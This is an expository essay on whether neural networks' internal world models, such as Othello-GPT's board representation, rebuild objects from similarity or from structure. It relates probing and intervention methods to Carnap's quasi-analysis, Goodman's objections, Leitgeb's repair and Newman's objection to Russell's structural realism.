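# Do learned world models rebuild objects from sensory similarity or from structure alone?

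## What do structure, representation and world model mean?

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks, report that some networks contain something like a game board, a map or a timeline, although they were trained only to predict the next symbol in a sequence. These reports revive a question from 1920s philosophy. In *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to rebuild the concepts of science from remembered similarities between one person's experiences, and he held that science ultimately describes only structure. That same year, the mathematician Max Newman argued against Bertrand Russell that we learn almost nothing from a claim about bare structure except how many things there are.

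The modern puzzle comes from Othello, a game on a grid of 64 squares in which a legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) retells a story about the game invented by the computer scientist Kenneth Li. Two friends call out their moves while a crow outside the window listens, unable to see the board. After countless games, the crow starts calling out moves of its own, nearly all of them legal. The friends find that it has laid out two sorts of seeds in a grid that matches their current position. They rearrange some seeds, and the crow's next call is legal only on the rearranged board. The crow stands in for Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves. What justifies saying that the seeds, or the numbers inside the network, represent a board?

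The seeds match the board square for square, an onlooker can read the position from them, and the crow's calls depend on them. But representation seems to require something more. A representation is about one particular thing, so it can be wrong. If the crow had misheard a move, we would want to say that its seeds showed the friends' game incorrectly rather than some other game correctly.

### Structure, isomorphism and symmetry

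Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, gave a definition of sameness of structure that is still useful. Two systems, each a set of objects with a relation among them, have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that two members of the first set stand in the first relation exactly when their partners stand in the second. Such a pairing is called an isomorphism. Structure is the pattern of a relation over a set of things, which isomorphic systems share whatever the things and the relation are in themselves.

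Newman gives the example of a society of four people. A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, and D knows A, but A and C are strangers, as are B and D. Four dots on a circle, with lines joining neighbouring dots, have the same structure as this society. The dots and lines don't have to resemble people and acquaintance, because the definition of structure depends only on which members are related to which.

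Newman stressed that a collection has structure only relative to a relation among its members. In his example the relation is acquaintance between people, which is fixed before anyone asks what structure it has. One could also define a relation afterwards by choosing pairs to produce a desired pattern, and Newman's argument against Russell depends on how easy that is.

There are 24 ways to pair four people with four dots, and eight of them are isomorphisms. A can go to any of the four dots and B to either neighbour of that dot, which leaves only one possible dot each for C and D. Eight pairings work because the ring has symmetries, which are ways of permuting a structure's members that leave the whole pattern unchanged. Moving everybody round by one place, or flipping the ring over, keeps all acquaintances next to each other, so the unlabelled drawing doesn't determine which dot is A.

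If a fifth person, E, joins the society and gets to know only A, then A is the only one with three acquaintances, E is the only one with one, and C is the only one who knows two people but does not know A. Each of these phrases is a structural description, meaning that it identifies something only by its place in a pattern of relations. B and D are still interchangeable, because each knows only A and C. When the pattern is less symmetric, more members have a structural description that fits only them.

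An isomorphism preserves all the structure of what it maps, but most useful maps leave out a great deal. Newman mentions the map of the London Underground, on which each station, with all its halls and passages, appears as a single dot. For networks, the relevant notion is usually the looser one of structural correspondence, a mapping from internal states to outside things that preserves a pattern of relations, perhaps only roughly.

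### From tokens to activations

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the same kind of network as the large language models behind current chatbots. Its input is a sequence of tokens, but each token is a move rather than a word or piece of a word, as in ordinary text. The network receives each token only as an entry number in a list. The number for D3 doesn't indicate that D3 is a square or that it lies next to E3.

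Beckmann and Queloz describe how a network processes a single token. The network first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for that token and adds information about its position in the sequence. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each with two parts. The attention part compares the current position with earlier ones and copies information from those that match best, so the vector for "bank" differs depending on whether "mud" or "money" came before. The second part, a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, works only on the vector at that position. It combines what attention has brought in and adds associations stored in the network's weights, the numbers set during training. Each part adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. After the last block, the network turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token, and the scores into probabilities.

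Training uses only those probabilities. The network predicts the next token, then an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly so that this token would have received a higher probability. This process repeats many times across the data. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), a study of networks that learn several variants of the game, used 20 million move sequences to train each single-variant network.

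An activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer for one input. The networks in *MetaOthello* have eight layers and vectors of 512 numbers, so each move in a game produces eight vectors. The numbers have no labels, and no engineer builds a board into them. According to Beckmann and Queloz, training favours distinctions between inputs that help predict what comes next, and a network will not learn distinctions that never help. A record of the discs would help because the legality of an Othello move depends on where they lie, but this doesn't establish that the network contains one.

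### Probes, interventions and distances

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen property off a network's activations. Suppose the property is whether square D3 is empty. The researchers run many games through the network, save the activation at some layer after each move, and label each one "empty" or "occupied" from the true state of the game. They train the probe on these pairs and test it on new games. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, w · x + b, where x is the activation, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. A positive total means "empty" and a negative one means "occupied". Geometrically, the probe fits a flat boundary between the two kinds of activation, and w is the direction perpendicular to it. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful probe might compute the board from traces of the moves, and its success would then reveal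 little about the network.

Even a perfect probe shows only that the information can be extracted, not that the network uses it. Testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention, the counterpart of moving the crow's seeds. Researchers change an activation during a run and check whether the output changes as the interpretation predicts. Chawla and colleagues add a multiple of a probe's direction to the activation and let the run continue. If the edit was supposed to turn one of the player's own discs into an opponent's disc, the network should now favour the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

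A third method compares distances. For a hundred city names, one can measure the distance between each pair of activations, which gives 4,950 numbers, and compare these with the distances between the real cities or with those from a different network given the same names. This needs no probe and tests a whole pattern at once, whereas a probe tests one property at a time. But it cannot detect changes that preserve all the distances, such as rotating or reflecting the whole set of activations. Like probing, it also doesn't intervene in the network's run, so it cannot show whether the network uses the pattern. *MetaOthello* compares probe directions for different games by the angles between them and looks for the rotation that best aligns one set with the other. It then turns to interventions, because two sets of directions can look alike even if the network uses them differently.

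### World models and simulators

In interpretability, a world model is an internal state from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines this idea formally. The definition has several parts, which apply to the Othello case as follows.

| Symbol | General meaning | In the Othello case |
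|---|---|---|
| W | the world | the game in progress |
| α | observation | writing down the moves |
| X | input data | the list of moves |
| f₁ | the earlier part of the network | the layers up to the one under study |
| Z | activations | the vectors at that layer |
| g | a simple read-out | a linear probe |
| M | the world model | the state of all 64 squares |
| φ | a simple description of the world | looking at the board and noting each square |

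The network contains the world model M if, for every state w of the world, φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))). The 64 entries read from the board must match those obtained by writing down the moves, running the first layers and applying the probe. In practice, a good approximation is enough. The probe g must be simple, because if it could be any function, the definition would exclude almost nothing. Researchers must therefore fix the permitted class of functions in advance.

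Li and colleagues add further conditions. A world model is learned if no equally simple function could extract it directly from the input, and emergent if none could extract it from the output. It is causal if it also determines some varying aspect of the network's output, which interventions test. The definition does not depend on how well the network performs. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a giant look-up table of move sequences, but they see no point in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

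The phrase "world model" has an older use in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from the results of its actions. There it means a simulator that predicts future states. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) traces this use to a system that David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built in 2018. One component compressed each observation into a short code, a second predicted future codes, and a third chose actions on that basis. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires such a model to predict how the environment changes under intervention, meaning an agent's action on the world, not an edit to activations.

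Melanie Mitchell's essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas that helps distinguish these uses. At the bottom is a look-up table. Next is a map of the solar system, which can show which planet is nearest the Sun. Above that is an orrery, whose moving parts also show where the planets will be tomorrow. At the top is a gravitational simulator, which can work out what would happen if the Sun were heavier. The interpretability sense requires only the map. Neither sense guarantees the other. For example, Li and colleagues point out that a network built as a simulator need not contain a world model by their definition. From here on, this report uses "world model" in the interpretability sense.

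### Two routes to objects

If a network does contain something like a board, its squares might have become distinct items in either of two ways, both of which appear in Carnap's book. The same is true of the cities and dates in a language model.

One way to rebuild objects is to group inputs by how alike they are. Carnap began with whole experiences, each containing everything a person sees, hears and feels at one moment, and a single relation that holds when a person remembers an earlier experience as similar to a later one. He hoped to recover qualities such as colours by collecting experiences that are all similar to each other, a method he called quasi-analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap describes this method as a reconstruction of how qualities are formed from similarity. In a network, the corresponding idea would be that similar inputs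 receive neighbouring activations, and that an object is a cluster of these activations.

The other route identifies each thing by its place in a pattern. Carnap's example, quoted in the encyclopedia's *Aufbau* supplement, is a railway map with no names on it. A reader can still work out which dot is which station by counting the lines that meet there, the stops between one junction and the next, and so on through the network. This method fails only where two stations have exactly the same position in the pattern, like B and D above. An Othello board has the same problem. Its 64 squares, related only by which ones are next to each other, have eight symmetries, as Newman's ring does, and the four corners are interchangeable.

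The routes can overlap, because similarity is itself a relation and so has a structure. They differ in whether another relation with the same pattern could replace similarity. The replacement would lose the qualities on the first route, where it matters that the relation is similarity, but would change nothing on the second.

What counts as likeness is less obvious for a model whose only input is text. Two of Carnap's experiences might share a patch of blue in nearly the same part of the visual field, but two tokens, taken alone, are either the same or different, and "cat" is no closer to "dog" than to "of". The usual answer is to look at the company that words keep, a phrase from the linguist J. R. Firth that *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) takes as its starting point. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*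 (2026) credits the underlying hypothesis, that words in similar contexts have similar meanings, to Zellig Harris in 1954. One can measure this likeness with co-occurrence statistics, which count how often words appear near each other in a body of text.

A second candidate is closer to what a transformer does in training. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses a table that records whether each word ever follows each context in the training text. By this measure, two contexts are alike to the extent that the same words can follow them. In Othello, two different lists of moves can lead to the same position with the same player to move. Exactly the same continuations are then legal, however little the lists have in common.

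Closeness between activations is a third candidate, but it results from training, so it could hardly be the starting point. The first two candidates come from the data. They differ from Carnap's relation because he took similarity between experiences as basic, something a person simply recollects. In text, a model has to infer the similarity between two words from where they occur relative to all the others, so starting from similarity would already mean relying on a pattern.

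## How did Carnap build objects from remembered similarity?

Carnap's *The Logical Structure of the World*, which philosophers often call the *Aufbau* after its German title, sets out a chain of definitions. The chain starts from a single undefined relation between experiences, and each definition uses only logic and concepts from earlier in the chain. Carnap wanted to define every concept that science needs in this way, including those of physics, psychology and the study of culture.

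Carnap ordered the chain by how we come to know things. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we learn about a society's religion from what its members think and feel and from its writings and buildings. We learn about another person's feelings from their voice and face, and about physical things from how they appear to our senses. We know only our own experiences directly, so Carnap put them first. He called his project a rational reconstruction, meaning that it replaces a mostly unconscious process with explicit definitions. He did not intend it to describe how people actually learn to see.

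### From experiences to qualities

Carnap's basic elements are whole momentary experiences, which have no parts within his system. Earlier empiricists, such as Locke and Hume, began with the smallest pieces of sensation, like a dot of colour at one point in the visual field, but Carnap thought Gestalt psychology had shown that people perceive wholes before parts. He therefore has to define "a patch of blue", "a sound" and "the left side of the visual field" later, in terms of whole experiences.

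Carnap wrote his basic relation, remembered similarity, as x Er y, where x is the earlier experience and y the later one. Leitgeb (2008), in *New Life for Carnap's Aufbau?*, explains the similarity more exactly by supposing that each sense has a space of possible qualities with distances between them. A point in the visual space is a particular colour at a particular place. Two experiences are similar if one contains a point p and the other a point q of the same space, and the distance between p and q is at most a small fixed number ε. For example, an experience with a light red spot in the upper left could be similar to a later one with a dark red spot slightly lower down.

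This explanation is not part of Carnap's system. Within the system, Er is in effect a list of pairs of experiences, and Carnap has to recover the colours and places from that list. He also restated his definitions as imaginary operations on such data, much like instructions in a computer program. Leitgeb quotes the philosopher Clark Glymour as saying that Carnap "wrote the first artificial intelligence program".

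Carnap first removed the direction of memory. Er runs only from earlier to later experiences, so he defined a broader similarity relation, Ae, which holds between x and y if x Er y, if y Er x, or if x and y are the same experience. Ae is the reflexive symmetric closure of Er. Carnap still used the direction of Er elsewhere, to derive a preliminary time order of experiences from chains of remembered similarity.

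Similarity of this kind is not transitive. Even if x is similar to y and y to z, x may not be similar to z, because small differences add up or because y resembles x in colour but z in sound. By contrast, "is the same car model as" is transitive and divides cars into separate classes, each of which can stand for one model. Frege and Russell had defined abstract objects as classes of this kind, and quasi-analysis extends their method to relations that are not transitive.

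Instead of separate classes, Carnap collected what he called similarity circles. A set X of experiences is a similarity circle if it meets two conditions:

- every two members of X are similar to each other;
- no experience outside X is similar to all the members of X.

These circles can overlap. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an experience that includes a purple patch may share one circle with experiences that have a red patch in a similar place, another with experiences that have a blue patch there, and a third with experiences that include a similar feeling. Each circle is supposed to stand for a region of qualities, such as the shades from red to purple around a certain place.

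To get from regions to single qualities, such as one exact shade at one place, Carnap looked at where circles overlap. Experiences that belong to several of the same circles presumably have something more specific in common. But two circles can also overlap by accident, because an experience belongs to many circles at once. For example, the circles for a red patch and a loud noise share a member whenever somebody sees red while hearing a loud noise. Carnap therefore intersected the circles step by step and left out a circle if it shared too few members with the intersection so far. He called the resulting sets quality classes. The philosopher Nelson Goodman and others later showed that this rule does not always exclude accidental overlaps.

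### Where quasi-analysis goes wrong

Goodman published the most detailed criticism of the method in 1951. One of his two main objections to the circles is easiest to see in an example with six experiences and three qualities.

| Experience | Qualities it contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | A |
| 2 | A and B |
| 3 | B |
| 4 | A and C |
| 5 | B and C |
| 6 | C |

If two experiences are similar whenever they share a quality, then quality A makes experiences 1, 2 and 4 similar to each other, B does the same for 2, 3 and 5, and C for 4, 5 and 6. This gives nine similar pairs. Quasi-analysis requires using only these pairs, without the qualities.

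Experience 1 is similar only to 2 and 4, which are similar to each other, so {1,2,4} is a similarity circle. Starting from 3 gives {2,3,5}, and starting from 6 gives {4,5,6}. These three circles match the qualities A, B and C. But 2, 4 and 5 are also similar to each other, and no other experience is similar to all three, because 1 is not similar to 5, 3 to 4, or 6 to 2. So {2,4,5} is also a similarity circle, and the method counts it as a fourth quality even though its three members have no quality in common. Goodman called this the difficulty of imperfect community.

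His other objection, the companionship difficulty, is that the method can lose a quality that only ever occurs together with another. Carnap had already given an example in a manuscript he completed in January 1923, which appeared in English as *Quasi-analysis* (2022). In it, twelve sounds are composed of the tones c, d, e, f, g and a, and two sounds are similar if they share a tone. The tone e occurs only in the chords c-e, c-e-g and c-e-a, always with c. These three chords don't form a similarity circle of their own, because the single tone c is similar to all of them. They are just part of the larger circle for c, so no circle corresponds to e, and the chord c-e gets the same description as the single tone c.

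The twelve sounds also produce two spurious circles. One contains d-f-a, f-a, c-e-a and c-f. Any two of these sounds share a tone, but no tone occurs in all four. Quasi-analysis therefore yields seven circles for six tones. Five are correct, two are spurious, and none corresponds to e.

Carnap had a way to remove the spurious circles. His manuscript sets four requirements for assigning qualities to a set of elements:

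1. Similar elements share at least one quality.
2. Elements that are not similar share none.
3. Elements that are similar to exactly the same things have exactly the same qualities.
4. No quality is superfluous, in the sense that one could delete it and still meet the other three requirements.

The requirement of economy deletes both spurious circles among the sounds. It would also delete {2,4,5}, because A already accounts for the similarity of 2 and 4, B for that of 2 and 5, and C for that of 4 and 5. However, Del Sordo and Mormann (2022) point out in *The significance of Quasizerlegung for Carnap's Aufbau and scientific philosophy in general* that Carnap mentions only two of the four requirements when he introduces the method in the book.

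Including all four would not have solved the problem. Suppose that experiences 2, 4 and 5 share a fourth quality, such as a faint hum. The nine similar pairs would be the same, but the economy rule would now delete a real quality. Nobody who has only the list of pairs could tell whether the hum exists. Similarly, removing the tone e from Carnap's chords would not change which of the twelve sounds are similar. The problem therefore lies in Carnap's data, which fit more than one set of qualities, and not in his procedure for analysing them. *A Representational Reconstruction of Carnap's Quasianalysis* connects this with a familiar problem in the philosophy of science, that different theories can fit the same evidence.

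Carnap knew about such cases and thought they would arise only in unfavourable circumstances. If a person has enough experiences and they vary enough, e will sometimes sound without c and so have its own circle. He added that where quasi-analysis failed, actual cognition would not produce normal results either. This is a reasonable defence against the companionship difficulty, since someone who had never heard e without c might well not recognise it as a separate tone.

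Varied experience is a weaker defence against imperfect community. In 2007, Leitgeb proved theorems about when quasi-analysis recovers the right qualities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whose article on Carnap Leitgeb co-wrote, they show that even a person with realistic experiences would probably get spurious circles. Leitgeb adds that the problems remain even if experience is varied enough to reproduce the full structure of the quality spaces. Using a relation among three or four experiences instead of two would not solve them either. A three-place relation would handle the six experiences above, but similar examples with larger groups would defeat it. If a similarity relation between whole experiences has a fixed, finite number of places, it cannot always carry enough information.

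The same theorems show that the method can work when the relation has the right structure. In 1914, Russell proposed defining a moment of time as a maximal set of events in which every two overlap in time. This is a similarity circle with overlap in place of similarity, but it doesn't produce spurious moments. In any finite group of events in which every two overlap, the last event to start must begin before any of the others ends, so there is a time when all of them are happening. This argument depends on time being a line. In a plane, three long strips can cross to form a triangle, so that each pair overlaps at a corner but no point lies in all three.

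Whether pairwise similarities reveal common qualities thus depends on how the qualities are structured, and someone who has only the similarities can't assume that the structure is the right kind. Carnap's similarity is all or nothing, which Leitgeb lists as one of its weaknesses. Distances between a network's activations come in degrees and so contain more information, but a researcher who sorts pairs of activations into "similar" and "dissimilar" discards that information and faces Carnap's problem again.

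### Sight as the five-dimensional sense

Carnap next defined a similarity relation between quality classes, which can separate the senses if quasi-analysis has produced the right classes. A chain of similar qualities can connect any colour at any place to any other colour at any other place, but no such chain connects a colour to a sound. A sense can therefore be defined as a set of quality classes connected by such chains. This definition separates the senses but does not identify which one is sight.

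Carnap identified sight by the number of dimensions in which its qualities vary. Visual qualities vary in five dimensions, two for place in the visual field and three for the hue, saturation and brightness of the colour. Friedman (1987), in *Carnap's Aufbau Reconsidered*, notes that on Carnap's account every other sense has two, three or four dimensions. Carnap could therefore define sight as the sense with five. This description is structural because it identifies sight by the pattern of its qualities and leaves out what seeing is like.

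In his 1961 preface to the second edition of *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928), Carnap acknowledged that the description still depends on biological and psychological laws about people with normal senses who are not colour-blind. He thought this was acceptable because the definition would then hold for any such person, whatever they had seen.

Goodman found a more basic mistake. Carnap used Karl Menger's mathematical definition of dimension, which depends on the boundary needed to separate a small region around a point from the rest of the space. On a line, the boundary is two points. On a surface it is a curve, and in a solid it is a surface. The dimension of a space is one more than the dimension of the boundaries it needs. But Carnap assumed that a person has only finitely many experiences, and therefore finitely many quality classes. In a finite collection, no boundary is needed,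 so every sense has dimension zero, and sight can no longer be distinguished by its dimension. Allowing infinitely many experiences would avoid this, but it would be an odd assumption in a system that starts from what one person can be aware of.

Leitgeb repairs both of Goodman's problems by changing the starting point. His basic elements are pieces of experience that each cover a limited range of qualities for a limited time, such as a range of reds in the upper left of the visual field during the last few moments. He uses two basic relations apart from set membership. One holds when a piece comes wholly before another. The other, written Ov, holds of a whole set of pieces when they all cover a common quality.

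Because Ov applies to sets of any size, imperfect community doesn't arise. Three pieces that overlap only in pairs don't satisfy Ov as a set of three. Ov also gives a new way to count dimensions, using Eduard Helly's theorem about convex regions, which are regions that contain the straight line between any two of their points. On a line, if every two regions in a finite group overlap, all of them have a point in common. In a plane, every three must be checked, as the crossing strips show, and in n dimensions, every n + 1. Leitgeb therefore defines a sense as k-dimensional if checking groups of k + 1 is always enough but checking groups of k is not. For sight, the groups to check have six members. This also works for finite collections if the pieces are spread widely enough over the space of qualities.

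Leitgeb's repair starts with pieces that already correspond to regions of qualities, which Carnap hoped to obtain from similarity circles. As Leitgeb says, the new system therefore doesn't need the first step of quasi-analysis. It shows how to get exact qualities, senses and dimensions from overlapping regions, but not how to get the regions from similarities between undivided experiences. Carnap later favored a similar starting point. In 1961 he called his reliance on a single basic concept "too artificial" and said that he would now begin with something like a particular red at a particular place and time.

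But Leitgeb's starting point is easier to relate to a physical system. The pieces could be patterns of activity in a nervous system's detectors, each responding to a limited range of stimuli. On that interpretation, the construction begins after the detectors have divided up the input.

### From colours to physical things

So far, everything belongs to one person's private experience. Carnap could separate the two dimensions of place from the three dimensions of colour, but he still had no physical objects. To get them, he assigned colours to points in space and time, each given by four numbers, three for position and one for time.

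Carnap projects each colour in the visual field outwards along a straight line of sight. The line doesn't determine how far away the colour is, since a small patch nearby can look the same as a large one far away. Carnap therefore listed twelve principles for assigning colours to points in space. The philosopher W. V. Quine summed up their aim as "the laziest world compatible with our experience". The person's viewpoint must move along a continuous path, and the projection must respect the order of experiences in time and the arrangement of neighbouring patches. Colours should change and move as slowly as possible, travel along paths that curve as little as possible, and stay the same distance from each other. Points that nobody is looking at may also receive colours if this makes the whole more continuous.

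A visual thing is then a group of neighbouring points whose colours stay fairly stable over time. One of these things is always close to the viewpoint, and when something touches it, the person feels the touch. Carnap defined this thing as the person's own body. Visual things become perceptual things when qualities from the other senses are added, so an apple has a taste and a texture as well as a colour. Principles of causality and substance help complete this world, and physics then replaces the qualities with numerical quantities. Carnap constructed other people and their experiences later, through their bodies.

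Carnap built the colours and the visual field from remembered similarity, and he took the physical world to be the simplest and most stable arrangement that fits them. An object is therefore more than a cluster of similar experiences. Two views of a cup from opposite sides may look quite different and still belong to the same object, because one continuous path through space accounts for both.

Quine objected in 1951 that this step is not a definition. Carnap's principles help us decide whether to accept a sentence such as "red is at this point", given everything we have experienced, but they provide no way to translate it into a sentence about experience. A definition would let us replace "is at" wherever it occurs. Without one, "is at" remains an additional undefined term. Quine thought this failure was unavoidable because only whole theories, not single sentences, have consequences for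 experience. New experiences can change which assignment of colours to points is best overall, including the colours of points that seemed settled.

Carnap largely accepted the criticism. In his 1961 preface, he admitted that he had given general principles for placing colours but "no clear operating rules". He gave up the claim that concepts of physical things can be defined in terms of experience, although he still thought they could be reduced to it in a looser sense. In *A diagrammatic reconstruction of Carnap's quasianalysis*, however, Toader (2004) argues that Quine's criticism fails and that earlier interpreters overlooked the concept of a local sign, a feature of a sensation that indicates its place.

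Leitgeb offers a different response. Let "col" be the assignment of colours to points, and let A[col] be a single long statement of all Carnap's principles for it. Take any sentence B[col] about the assignment, for example that it puts red at a certain point. It can then be replaced by

∃x (A[x] ∧ B[x]),

which means that some assignment satisfies all the principles and puts red at that point. The undefined term has gone, and only logic, mathematics and terms for experience remain. Philosophers call this a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey. One could instead define col as *the* assignment that satisfies the principles, but this would require exactly one assignment to do so, and several might do equally well.

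The Ramsey sentence has the same consequences for experience as the original sentence together with Carnap's principles, but it need not mean the same thing or even be true in all the same circumstances. Carnap had wanted translations that were true under the same conditions as the originals. Leitgeb thus counts Goodman's problems as solvable by changing the construction, but regards Quine's problem as a serious one that the new system avoids by requiring less of its translations.

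### The railway map without names

If all concepts start from one person's experiences, it is also unclear how they could describe a world that is the same for everyone, because no two people have the same series of experiences. Carnap answered that science describes only the structure of experiences, which people can share even if the experiences themselves differ.

Carnap uses a railway map without names to show how structure can identify objects. Suppose the map covers Eurasia, does not show distances correctly, and has twenty junctions where eight lines meet, more than at any other junction. For each of the twenty, we can count the stations along each line before the next junction. No two are likely to match in all eight numbers. If some do, we can compare how many lines meet at their neighbouring junctions and whether those neighbours connect directly to each other. We can then name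 the dots on the map by comparing these descriptions with the actual railway.

If two stations had the same place in the whole network, Carnap next brought in other relations to tell them apart. The stations might differ in some other geographical respect, and if they didn't, one could use the relations studied by any other science.

If even this left two places alike, Carnap concluded that any scientific description of one would also fit the other, though he didn't claim that they were really the same place. A person could be in one and not in the other, but this difference would be only subjective, because somebody just like them in the other place could also say "I am here and not there." The claim that science cannot distinguish such places is much stronger than the claim that most stations on a real map have unique descriptions, and the map example does not establish it.

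The same strategy applies to relations. Friedman compares the order of moments in time with the order of points along a line. The two orders have the same structure on their own, but they fit differently into a larger pattern, because the line is part of a three-dimensional space and the order of time is not. This is why Carnap wanted all the concepts of science to belong to a single system. The more relations a pattern includes, the fewer symmetries it is likely to have.

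Carnap's definition of sight works like the description of a junction on the railway map, but in both cases one relation keeps its ordinary meaning. The lines on the map stand for railway connections, and the definition of sight rests on remembered similarity. Carnap tried to define even remembered similarity by its structure, using what he called founded relations, which are natural relations that can be experienced.

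### Reduction or objectivity?

Philosophers disagree about the purpose of Carnap's construction. On the older reading, which Quine and Goodman defended, Carnap was trying to reduce science to sense experience. Russell had proposed that the external world is a logical construction from sense data, and Carnap came closest to carrying out that plan. If that was the aim, the failure to define "is at" is decisive, because it occurs where the construction should move from experience to physical things. This reading dominated English-language philosophy for decades. A. J. Ayer's popular book *Language, Truth, and Logic* spread it in 1936, and Carnap's book did not appear in English until 1967.

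Friedman argued in 1987 that the older reading of Carnap misses the main point, and Alan Richardson developed a similar view in a 1998 book. On their reading, Carnap wanted to explain how knowledge can be objective although it begins with private experience. According to Leitgeb, a translated scientific sentence may contain both logical terms and terms for what is given in experience on the older reading, but only logical terms on the newer one, which is a stronger claim.

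The book gives Friedman good evidence. Much of Carnap's construction takes place within private experience, before there are any physical things. Carnap treated even sensations as needing a place in the structure, whereas someone who only wanted to reduce physics to sensations could have started with them and skipped much of this work. He could not define particular colours until he had physical objects to refer to. Green, for example, is defined as the colour of foliage. He also said repeatedly that starting from experience was a choice. One could instead build a system on physical objects, and he thought such a system would suit the empirical sciences better.

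Carnap's 1961 preface also supports the older reading. In it, he described the book's main problem as whether one can reconstruct all concepts from those that refer to what is immediately given. His later preference for starting with particular reds at particular places also fits this reading better than Friedman's. But he wrote the preface more than thirty years after the book, and after Quine and Goodman had published their criticisms, so it is weaker evidence of what he intended in the 1920s.

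Other interpreters reject the choice between these two readings. Toader (2015) proposes in *Objectivity and understanding* that Carnap was looking for conditions under which science could achieve objectivity and understanding together. Del Sordo and Mormann connect quasi-analysis with neutral monism, the view that the world consists of elements that are in themselves neither mental nor physical. They admit that their account of Carnap's early project involves much guesswork. Friedman's reading explains more of the book's unusual features than the older one does, but it does not show that Carnap cared only about structure.

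The two main readings also differ on what it would mean to replace remembered similarity with another relation that has the same pattern. One of the resulting sets would still satisfy the definition of sight. On the older reading, that set would have nothing to do with sight. On Friedman's reading, it is largely an advantage that the definition doesn't depend on particular contents, because people whose sensations differ can arrive at the same concepts.

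The label "structural realist" fits Carnap only loosely. Structural realism is the view that successful theories describe the structure of a world that exists independently of us, even if they are wrong about what that world is like in other ways. John Worrall gave the view its modern form in 1989 to explain what survives when one successful theory replaces another. Carnap agreed that science describes structure, but the structure in his main system is that of one person's experience, and he did not present it as a copy of something behind that experience.

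He also refused to take a side on whether such a hidden world exists. The *Aufbau* excludes that question from science. His essay "Pseudoproblems in Philosophy", also from 1928, goes further and, according to the 1961 preface, treats both realism and idealism about the external world as sentences without factual content. Russell is a better example of a structural realist. He held that we can learn from physics the structure of the unperceived causes of our perceptions, and Newman attacked this claim.

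## What does Newman's objection prove, and what answers it?

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell asked what we can know about events that nobody perceives, such as those inside the Sun. All our evidence for them comes from our own perceptions, which he called percepts. He concluded that we can know the structure of the unperceived world but nothing else about it.

Russell began with the fact that people who look at the same table from different sides have different percepts that fit together. One can arrange these percepts around a centre, roughly according to the laws of perspective, and common sense places the table at that centre. Russell thought this was no accident and inferred that unperceived events fill the rest of the arrangement. Newman compares this to an inference about a large white screen on which a red pattern appears wherever one treats the surface. If the treated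 patches all look like parts of a set of concentric circles, one can reasonably conclude that the circles continue across the untreated parts.

Russell also assumed that different percepts have different causes. When someone hears notes of different pitches, the stimuli must differ too, and they form a series in some respect that corresponds to pitch, although we cannot know what that respect is like in itself. Newman says that, on this view, we know about unperceived things only what one could tell a blind man about a picture.

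Newman found much of this attractive. It gave a clear meaning even to the question of whether matter consists of atoms, which he took to mean whether the structure of matter falls into groups that we can describe separately and then treat as single items. But he denied that structure could be all we know.

### The theorem and its proof

Russell's claim amounts to saying that some relation R gives the unperceived events a certain structure W. We know nothing else about R. Newman pointed out that such a statement is true of any collection with the right number of members.

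The proof is short. Take any set M with a relation S on it that has the structure W, and any collection X with as many members as M. Pair the members of M with those of X one to one, and write f(m) for the partner of m. Now define a relation R on X:

R holds between f(m) and f(n) exactly when S holds between m and n.

The pairing f is then an isomorphism, because R was defined to make it one, so X has the structure W with respect to R. The proof doesn't depend on what the members of X are. If X has more members than M, part of X has the structure W and the rest can remain unrelated. If X has fewer, no such pairing exists, so the claim does imply that X has at least as many members as M.

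Newman's example of four people acquainted in a ring shows how little a claim about structure alone excludes. The four people can be placed on the ring in 24 ways, but because the ring has eight symmetries, these give only three different patterns of who knows whom.

| Ring | Neighbouring pairs | Person opposite A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB, BC, CD, DA | C |
| 2 | AB, BD, DC, CA | D |
| 3 | AC, CB, BD, DA | B |

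Only the first ring shows who knows whom. The other two are sets of pairs with no ordinary name, and both place A next to C, although A and C don't know each other. But if any set of pairs counts as a relation, all three rings are relations with the same structure. So the statement "some relation arranges these four people in a ring" would be true even if none of them had ever met.

Saying that *acquaintance* arranges the four people in a ring is quite different. They form six pairs, and each pair may or may not be acquainted, so there are 64 possible patterns of acquaintance. Only three of them are rings, so the statement excludes the other 61. Newman was careful not to object to claims about the structure of a relation that we have fixed before asking what structure it has.

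The same distinction applies to neural networks. If a researcher measures the distances between activations at a certain layer and finds that they match the distances between cities, the researcher has discovered something about a relation specified in advance. Someone who says only that *some* relation among the activations has the pattern of the map is making Russell's kind of claim.

### Real relations and important ones

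Russell used the name "causal continuity" for the relation that gives the world its structure. Newman replied that the name doesn't help. If we know directly what causal continuity is, we know something about the unperceived world that is not structural. Otherwise, the name just stands for whatever relation has the right pattern.

A more promising defence is that rings 2 and 3 are not real relations. Newman took this seriously and made it precise. He called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, so that one can define it only by listing them. For example, if we define a relation among four events, a, α, β and γ, just by listing the pairs it holds between (a and α, a and β, a and γ), that relation is fictitious.

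However, the same pairs also stand in the relation "has a name from a different alphabet". This relation is silly, but it counts as real because it is not a bare list. Newman thought we could always find a relation like this. Russell claims to know at least one structure of the world, so we can draw a map with that structure, label its dots, and give each event the label of its dot. We can then use these labels as names to define real relations with any pattern we like.

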